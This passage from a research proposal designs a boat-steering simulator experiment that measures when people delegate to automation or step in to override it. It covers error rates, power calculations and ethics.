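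The chance to step in later affects whether people delegate in the first place, so in some crossings the experimenter includes only one of the two decisions to measure it separately.

| Kind of crossing | Number in each block of 25 | Who sets control at the start | Can the participant change it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 | The participant | Yes |
| Locked | 5 | The participant | No |
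| Assigned | 5 | The computer, which always chooses the machine | Yes |

A padlock on the screen marks the locked crossings before the participant chooses. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) argues for one-shot choices like these, which isolate the decision to rely on a machine from the many small decisions of ordinary use. The assigned crossings give everyone the same number of chances to intervene. Without them, a cautious person who seldom delegated would have few chances to miss a failure. The standard crossings show how delegation and intervention affect each other, for example whether people are slower to override a machine they chose themselves.

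### What changes between blocks

The experiment has eight blocks, one for each combination of a better or worse machine, two types of error and two delay charges. Participants first steer manually for one session, then complete the blocks in a balanced order over two sessions of about an hour each.

One type of machine misses hazards, holding its course towards another vessel. The other gives false alarms, swerving to avoid a vessel that poses no danger and running onto a sandbank. Each error loses 50 points, as in Sanchez's farm task. The screen shows the boat's planned path in every crossing. A pilot study should check that the two errors are equally noticeable, as in Jackson and colleagues' experiment.

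Before each block, participants watch 50 speeded-up crossings by the machine they are about to use. The preview's failure rate matches the machine's true rate as closely as possible. Everyone therefore starts with representative evidence, and the experimenter can rule out an unlucky sample as the reason for a poor choice.

### Measuring each person's own success

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) argues that researchers should compare decisions made with AI against decisions that people made without its influence. This experiment uses each participant's manual success rate as the baseline. Participants practise until their success rate stops improving, then complete 100 manual crossings that are used to estimate it.

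The standard error of a success rate is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], where *p* is the true rate and *n* the number of crossings. When the true rate is 0.80, the standard error is 0.063 after 40 crossings and 0.04 after 100.

For someone who succeeds 80% of the time by hand, the delegation rule gives a threshold of 0.80 − 2/100 = 0.78. The experimenter sets the better machine's success rate at 0.88 and the worse one's at 0.68, 0.10 above and below the threshold.

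If the estimate of manual success is off by more than 0.10, one of these machines will be on the wrong side of the true threshold. This would happen to about one participant in nine with 40 manual crossings, and one in 80 with 100. The extra 20 minutes of steering are worthwhile because every later judgement about delegation depends on this estimate.

In a block of 25 crossings, a success rate of 0.88 means 22 safe crossings and three failures, and a rate of 0.68 means 17 safe crossings and eight failures. The experimenter fixes these totals and randomises the order. Other participants' rates will need slight rounding to give whole numbers of crossings. The traffic also has to be hard enough to steer through. If a participant succeeded 92% of the time by hand, the better machine would have to succeed every time, and for a more skilled participant it would need a success rate above 100%.

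Fitting the machine to the person avoids a problem that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identified in an earlier study of fake hotel reviews. The AI in that study was so much better than the participants that they would have done better by always following it. Such a design can show that people follow advice too little, but it gives them almost no reason to decide case by case whether to follow it.

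The first session also includes 40 practice takeovers, and in half of them the boat is about to collide. These measure how often the person can rescue a failing boat and how often they cause a collision by taking over a working one.

### Replaying every crossing

When a participant takes over, nobody sees what the machine would have done, so the simulator saves the traffic and random numbers behind each crossing and later reruns the crossing with the machine in control throughout. The replay determines whether the delay charge applies. Participants see only the total charge at the end of the block, because an operator at sea would not find out after each takeover what the machine would have done.

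The replay works only if the other vessels follow fixed routes or fixed rules. If a ferry's captain could react to the participant's steering, the experimenter would have to guess how the captain would have reacted to the machine.

A replay shows the outcome, but participants have to decide before they know it. To judge their decisions fairly, the experimenter also needs the probability of a collision at the moment of choice, and can estimate it by running thousands of crossings that look alike at that moment. The simplest version uses three kinds of situation, which participants learn to recognise in the first session.

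Suppose a participant, Ana, rescues 70% of failing boats and causes a collision in 15% of unneeded takeovers. Each unneeded takeover then loses her an average of 15 points from collisions plus the delay charge, which comes to 20 points with the small charge and 60 with the large one. Under the intervention rule, she should take over when the probability of failure is above 22% with the small charge and above 46% with the large one.

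| Situation on the screen | Probability that the machine will collide | Expected loss if Ana leaves it alone | Expected loss if she steps in, small charge | Expected loss if she steps in, large charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | 5 | 20.5 | 58.5 |
| Doubtful | 35% | 35 | 23.5 | 49.5 |
| Alarming | 80% | 80 | 28 | 36 |

Ana should leave the machine alone when the situation is clear and step in when it is alarming. When the situation is doubtful, she should step in if the charge is small and wait if it is large. Someone who understands the costs will behave differently in the two blocks even though the screen looks the same.

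The better and worse machines differ only in how often each situation occurs. A doubtful situation is equally dangerous with either machine, so a participant who intervenes less in such situations with the machine they trust more is making a mistake the experimenter can detect.

The locked crossings are necessary because the option to step in can make it worthwhile to delegate even to the worse machine. Suppose that machine's crossings are 48% clear, 27% doubtful and 25% alarming. With the small charge, a perfect supervisor would lose about 16 points per crossing by delegating to it and stepping in when appropriate. Ana would lose 22 by steering by hand and 32 by leaving the machine alone. She should therefore refuse this machine in a locked crossing but could be right to use it in a standard one.

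### Four error rates

The experiment yields four rates for each participant:

- The over-delegation rate is the share of locked crossings with the worse machine in which the participant delegates.
- The under-delegation rate is the share of locked crossings with the better machine in which the participant keeps control.
- The missed intervention rate is the share of assigned crossings in which stepping in has the smaller expected loss but the participant leaves the machine alone.
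- The needless intervention rate is the share of assigned crossings in which leaving the machine alone has the smaller expected loss but the participant steps in.

All four depend on expected results, even though the delay charge depends on what the machine would actually have done. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call reliance judged by expected results strategy-graded and reliance judged by actual results outcome-graded. They imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Grading by outcome makes following the advice right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

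Grading by outcome would also misclassify choices in this experiment. If Ana delegates to the better machine, the boat still collides 12% of the time, and each of those choices would count as over-reliance. If she delegates to the worse machine, the boat crosses safely 68% of the time, and those choices would count as appropriate.

Ana meets 20 locked crossings with each machine. Her 40 assigned crossings consist of 26 clear, eight doubtful and six alarming situations, divided equally between the two delay charges. Her invented results are:

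| Error | Chances to make it | Times she made it | Rate | Expected points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-delegation | 20 | 6 | 30% | 60 |
| Under-delegation | 20 | 8 | 40% | 80 |
| Missed intervention | 10 | 4 | 40% | 119 |
| Needless intervention | 30 | 2 | 7% | 30 |

Each delegation error loses 10 points, because Ana can expect 28 points by hand, 38 with the better machine and 18 with the worse one. The loss from an intervention error varies more. She failed to intervene in two doubtful situations with the small charge, losing 11.5 points each time, and in two alarming situations, losing 52 points with the small charge and 44 with the larger one. Her rates of under-delegation and missed intervention are equal, but she lost more points through missed interventions, so researchers should report points as well as rates.

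### How this compares with other measures of reliance

Researchers who study advice from AI have not settled on a common measure. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. They recommend giving both equal attention.

Ten of the studies used two measures that require people to answer both before and after they see the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. If someone is wrong at first in 30 cases where the AI is right and switches in 21 of them, their relative AI reliance is 70%.

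Two other studies measured what Raees and Papangelis call dominance, or how much the technology pushes people towards better or worse decisions. The labels for reliance can be confusing because they differ between schemes. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows that switching from a wrong answer to follow correct advice counts as "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

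These measures work better for quiz answers than for steering a boat, because Ana can't steer past a ferry by hand and then decide whether to let the machine do it instead. If she hands over control, researchers know how often she hits ferries in general, but not whether she would have hit that one.

A single score for appropriate reliance can also hide whether people have learned to tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the improvement was not evidence that they had become better at judging the advice.

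Guo and colleagues offer a way to separate these two abilities. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. They then compare four average scores:

- The baseline is the better of always relying on the person and always relying on the machine.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information.
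- The third score belongs to an ideal decision-maker who has to rely on the machine exactly as often as the participant did.
- The last is the participant's actual expected score.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the third score, and it comes from using the machine too much or too little. The discrimination loss is the gap between the third score and the participant's score, and it comes from using the machine in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline.

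In the locked crossings, Ana would average 28 points by either always steering or always delegating, so the baseline is 28. With perfect choices, she would average 33. She delegated 18 times out of 40, and if all 18 had been to the better machine, she would have averaged 32.5. She actually averaged 29.5.

Ana's reliance loss is (33 − 32.5)/5 = 10%, and her discrimination loss is (32.5 − 29.5)/5 = 60%. She delegated about as often as she should have, but often to the wrong machine. She needs help telling the machines apart, and persuading her to trust them all more or less would do little good.

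Guo and colleagues found a similar result when they reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions. Most of the participants' loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. They also relied on the AI too much, but this accounted for little of the loss.

### How many people and how many failures

Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether a second task increases over-delegation, and compares each person with themselves. Let *d* be the average change divided by the standard deviation of the change across people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed is roughly:

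*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*²

For *d* = 0.4 this gives 49, and a correction for small samples raises it to about 52. If the standard deviation were 25 percentage points, the experiment could detect an average change of 10 points in the over-delegation rate.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, considers an effect size of 0.4 a good first estimate of the smallest effect worth looking for in psychology. He warns that comparing groups, or testing whether one factor changes the effect of another, requires 100, 200 or even more people. *Visual working memory as the substrate for mental rotation* gives an example in which testing how two within-person factors combine required 126 people.

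A sample of 52 would therefore be enough to show that people over-delegate more when they are busy, but not that this happens mainly with machines that make misses. A sample of 128 would allow both tests and divides evenly among eight block orders. Response times need even more data. For an effect of 0.1, the mental-rotation paper cites a recommendation of at least 1,600 observations per condition, but 128 people would provide only 1,280 even if each took control ten times under each delay charge.

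When failures are rare, adding participants does not increase the number of failures each person sees. At 95% reliability, a person who completes 60 crossings sees three failures on average and has about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of seeing none. In a sample of 128, about six people would see no failures. At 99% reliability, more than half would see none. Giving each person an average of 12 failures would take 240 crossings at 95% reliability and 1,200 at 99%.

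The proposed machines fail much more often than this, which makes the error rates measurable but the task less realistic. People are likely to watch more closely when one crossing in eight goes wrong than when one in a thousand does. The experiment can compare explanations for people's errors, but it would probably underestimate how often people fail to intervene when a boat is very reliable.

### What each explanation predicts

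People might make these errors because of how much they trust the machine, how that trust compares with their self-confidence, how busy they are, or how much they dislike giving up control. The experimenter can influence the first three.

The experimenter can change trust by rearranging the preview so that the machine's failures come near the beginning or near the end. Sanchez's participants reported the least trust when errors came late, so early failures should leave people with more trust even though the machine's record is the same. A short replay of the participant's own manual crossings, with the collisions early or late, can shift self-confidence in the same way. The experimenter can change workload by asking participants to count radio messages for extra points. Each version of the preview, replay and workload appears in four of the eight blocks, and the combinations differ from person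 to person.

| Explanation | Condition | Over-delegation | Under-delegation | Missed interventions | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Machine's failures come early in the preview | More | Less | More | Fewer |
| Trust relative to self-confidence | Participant's own collisions come late in the replay | More | Less | More | Fewer |
| Workload | Participant also counts radio messages | More | Less | More | Fewer |
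| Dislike of losing control | None needed | Low throughout | High throughout | Low throughout | High throughout |

The first three explanations predict the same changes in errors, so the experimenter also needs ratings of trust and self-confidence to distinguish them. If trust is responsible, the trust rating should rise along with delegation. If self-confidence also matters, people should delegate more after watching their own late collisions, while their trust in the machine stays the same. If workload is responsible, people should delegate more without a change in either rating.

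The trust prediction also explains why a general rise in trust is a poor remedy. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), people who overestimate an AI hand over more work that they should have kept, while those who underestimate it avoid some of these mistakes but lose some of the benefits of using it.

The second task can also change which choices are right, because people who steer by hand will miss more messages. If they lose 6 points per crossing as a result, the total burden of manual control rises from 2 points to 8, and Ana's threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.72. Delegating to the worse machine, at 0.68, would still be wrong. If the loss exceeded 10 points, delegating to that machine would become correct, and the experimenter would have to stop counting it as an error.

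### Paying to keep control

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) is the closest precedent for the delegation part of this experiment, and it found a strong preference for keeping control. People either picked the winning shape of two themselves or delegated the choice to an algorithm. The winner was random, so their own choices were right half the time. For each choice, they saw the algorithm's success rate and its fee. The analysis covered 50 people.

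People failed to delegate about 47% of the time when delegating was the better choice, but delegated only 5% of the time when it was the worse choice. Overconfidence explained little of this difference, since the figures were about 43% and 8% after Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues accounted for how accurate people thought they were. People also estimated fairly accurately how well they were delegating, which suggests that many knowingly gave up money to make their own choices.

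With £10 at stake, the average person delegated half the time only when the algorithm was worth £3.15 more than choosing for themselves. That would be about 32 points on Ana's scale. The better machine is worth only 10 points more than steering by hand, so if people were as reluctant to hand over the boat, most would refuse to use the machine and the experiment would show little except under-delegation.

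The protocol ends with 20 extra locked crossings that offer a bonus of 0 to 50 points for using the better machine. To estimate how much a participant values control, the experimenter finds the bonus at which they delegate half the time, then subtracts the effects of their beliefs about the machine and themselves.

The preference may be weaker in other tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment by Owens and colleagues in which people could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer quiz questions. Given their own beliefs, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* cites evidence that people sometimes find choice undesirable, and argues that people whose decisions turn out badly will give up control for economic security. Participants who repeatedly hit ferries may therefore be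 glad to give up control.

*Control and Effort Costs Influence the Motivational Consequences of Choice* treats the appeal of choosing as dependent on both the control a choice gives and the effort it takes. To separate these, the experiment raises the charge for manual steering from 2 points to 12 in half of the bonus crossings. Someone who cares only about points should respond to this increase as they would to a 10-point bonus for delegating.

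### An optional condition with two people

In a further session, two participants' boats could meet in a channel too narrow for both. Each person chooses whether to delegate without seeing the other's choice, and a boat that holds its course earns 10 extra points, which makes the encounter a game of chicken. In half the crossings, the other boat belongs to someone playing at the same time. In the rest, it follows a recording of an earlier participant, and the experimenter tells the participant this. Comparing the two kinds of crossing shows whether people delegate differently when someone can respond to them.

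The replay method is less reliable here, because the other person might have steered differently if the machine had stayed in control. The experimenter would need to average results across many pairs for each combination of manual and automatic boats. Participants should also rate their own machine, the other machine and the other person separately. The two members of a pair influence each other, so the sample size is the number of pairs, and a sample of 52 pairs requires 104 people.

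### Pitfalls

Asking about trust can change the behaviour that the experimenter wants to explain. Raees and Papangelis report that making people think harder about AI advice often improves their reliance on it, and a trust question might do the same. Srinivasan and Thomason found almost no difference between people who gave ratings and people who did not, but their participants had time to think before each answer anyway. It is safest to ask about trust in a random half of the blocks and compare behaviour with the other half.

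The questions should also separate beliefs from attitudes. Participants can estimate how many of the next 100 crossings the machine would complete safely, then rate how much they trust it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about a computer adviser improved people's judgement of its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. A researcher who measured only that judgement would have expected a larger change in behaviour.

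Default settings are another risk. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that a default can steer people's decisions whatever the options contain. If the boat started under machine control unless the participant objected, a participant too tired to object would appear to be delegating. In the standard and locked crossings, both options should therefore require a key press, with the keys swapped between participants. If a participant presses neither key, the computer cancels the crossing and deducts a fixed number of points.

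Participants may also become better at steering. If Ana's success by hand rose from 80% to 92%, her threshold would be 0.90 and the "better" machine would be worse than she is. Another 40 manual crossings at the end would reveal a change that large. Researchers can then score participants against a threshold that moves gradually from the first estimate to the last, and leave out blocks in which the threshold passes either machine's success rate.

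Finally, losing points matters little to participants. The experimenter can pay them for ten crossings drawn at random at the end, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did, so that every crossing matters equally. An additional block could multiply every gain and loss by ten. This would not change the thresholds, so any change in behaviour must come from the size of the stakes or from participants' feelings about them. Even this block would not show how people act when someone could drown. Nearly all the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, and a second sample of working boat operators would show whether experience changes the results.

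### Analysis, preregistration and ethics

Each participant makes dozens of related decisions, so the analysis cannot treat every decision as if it came from a different person. Ranes and colleagues and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues both used mixed-effects models, which estimate an overall pattern while letting individuals differ from it. For the locked crossings, a suitable model is:

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a* + *bA* + *cT* + *dS* + *eW*

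*P* is the probability of delegating, *A* is the machine's advantage in points, *T* is the trust rating, *S* is self-confidence and *W* is whether there is a second task. *a* and *b* vary from person to person. A high *a* means someone delegates often in general, and a high *b* means their choices follow the machine's real advantage. If people compare trust with self-confidence, *c* should be positive and *d* should be negative and similar in size. If only trust matters, *d* should be close to zero.

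People use rating scales differently, so the model should include two separate terms, each person's average trust and how far each of their ratings differs from that average. The second term shows whether people delegate more when they trust a machine more than they usually do. A similar model for the assigned crossings can predict interventions from the situation on the screen, the delay charge and trust. This model also needs to distinguish good interventions from bad ones, because Ranes and colleagues define intervention to include overriding automation that was working correctly, and a simple count would mix the two.

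Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their hypotheses, sample size, scoring rules and criteria for excluding participants. With four error rates, two types of error and four explanations, they have many chances to find an effect by luck. They should specify one main test for each explanation and the result that would count against it. For trust, the main test could be whether early failures in the preview increase delegation in locked crossings. If the trust ratings do not change, the experiment did not alter trust and cannot test that explanation.

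An ethics board should approve the study first, as one did for the army aviators. The physical risk is small, but participants need a guaranteed minimum payment that they keep even if they leave early. Everything they read about the machines is true, but the order of the previews is meant to influence them, so the researchers should explain the purpose of that order afterwards. If working operators take part, their employers must not see individual results, because a high rate of missed interventions over only ten crossings in a computer game could affect someone's job.
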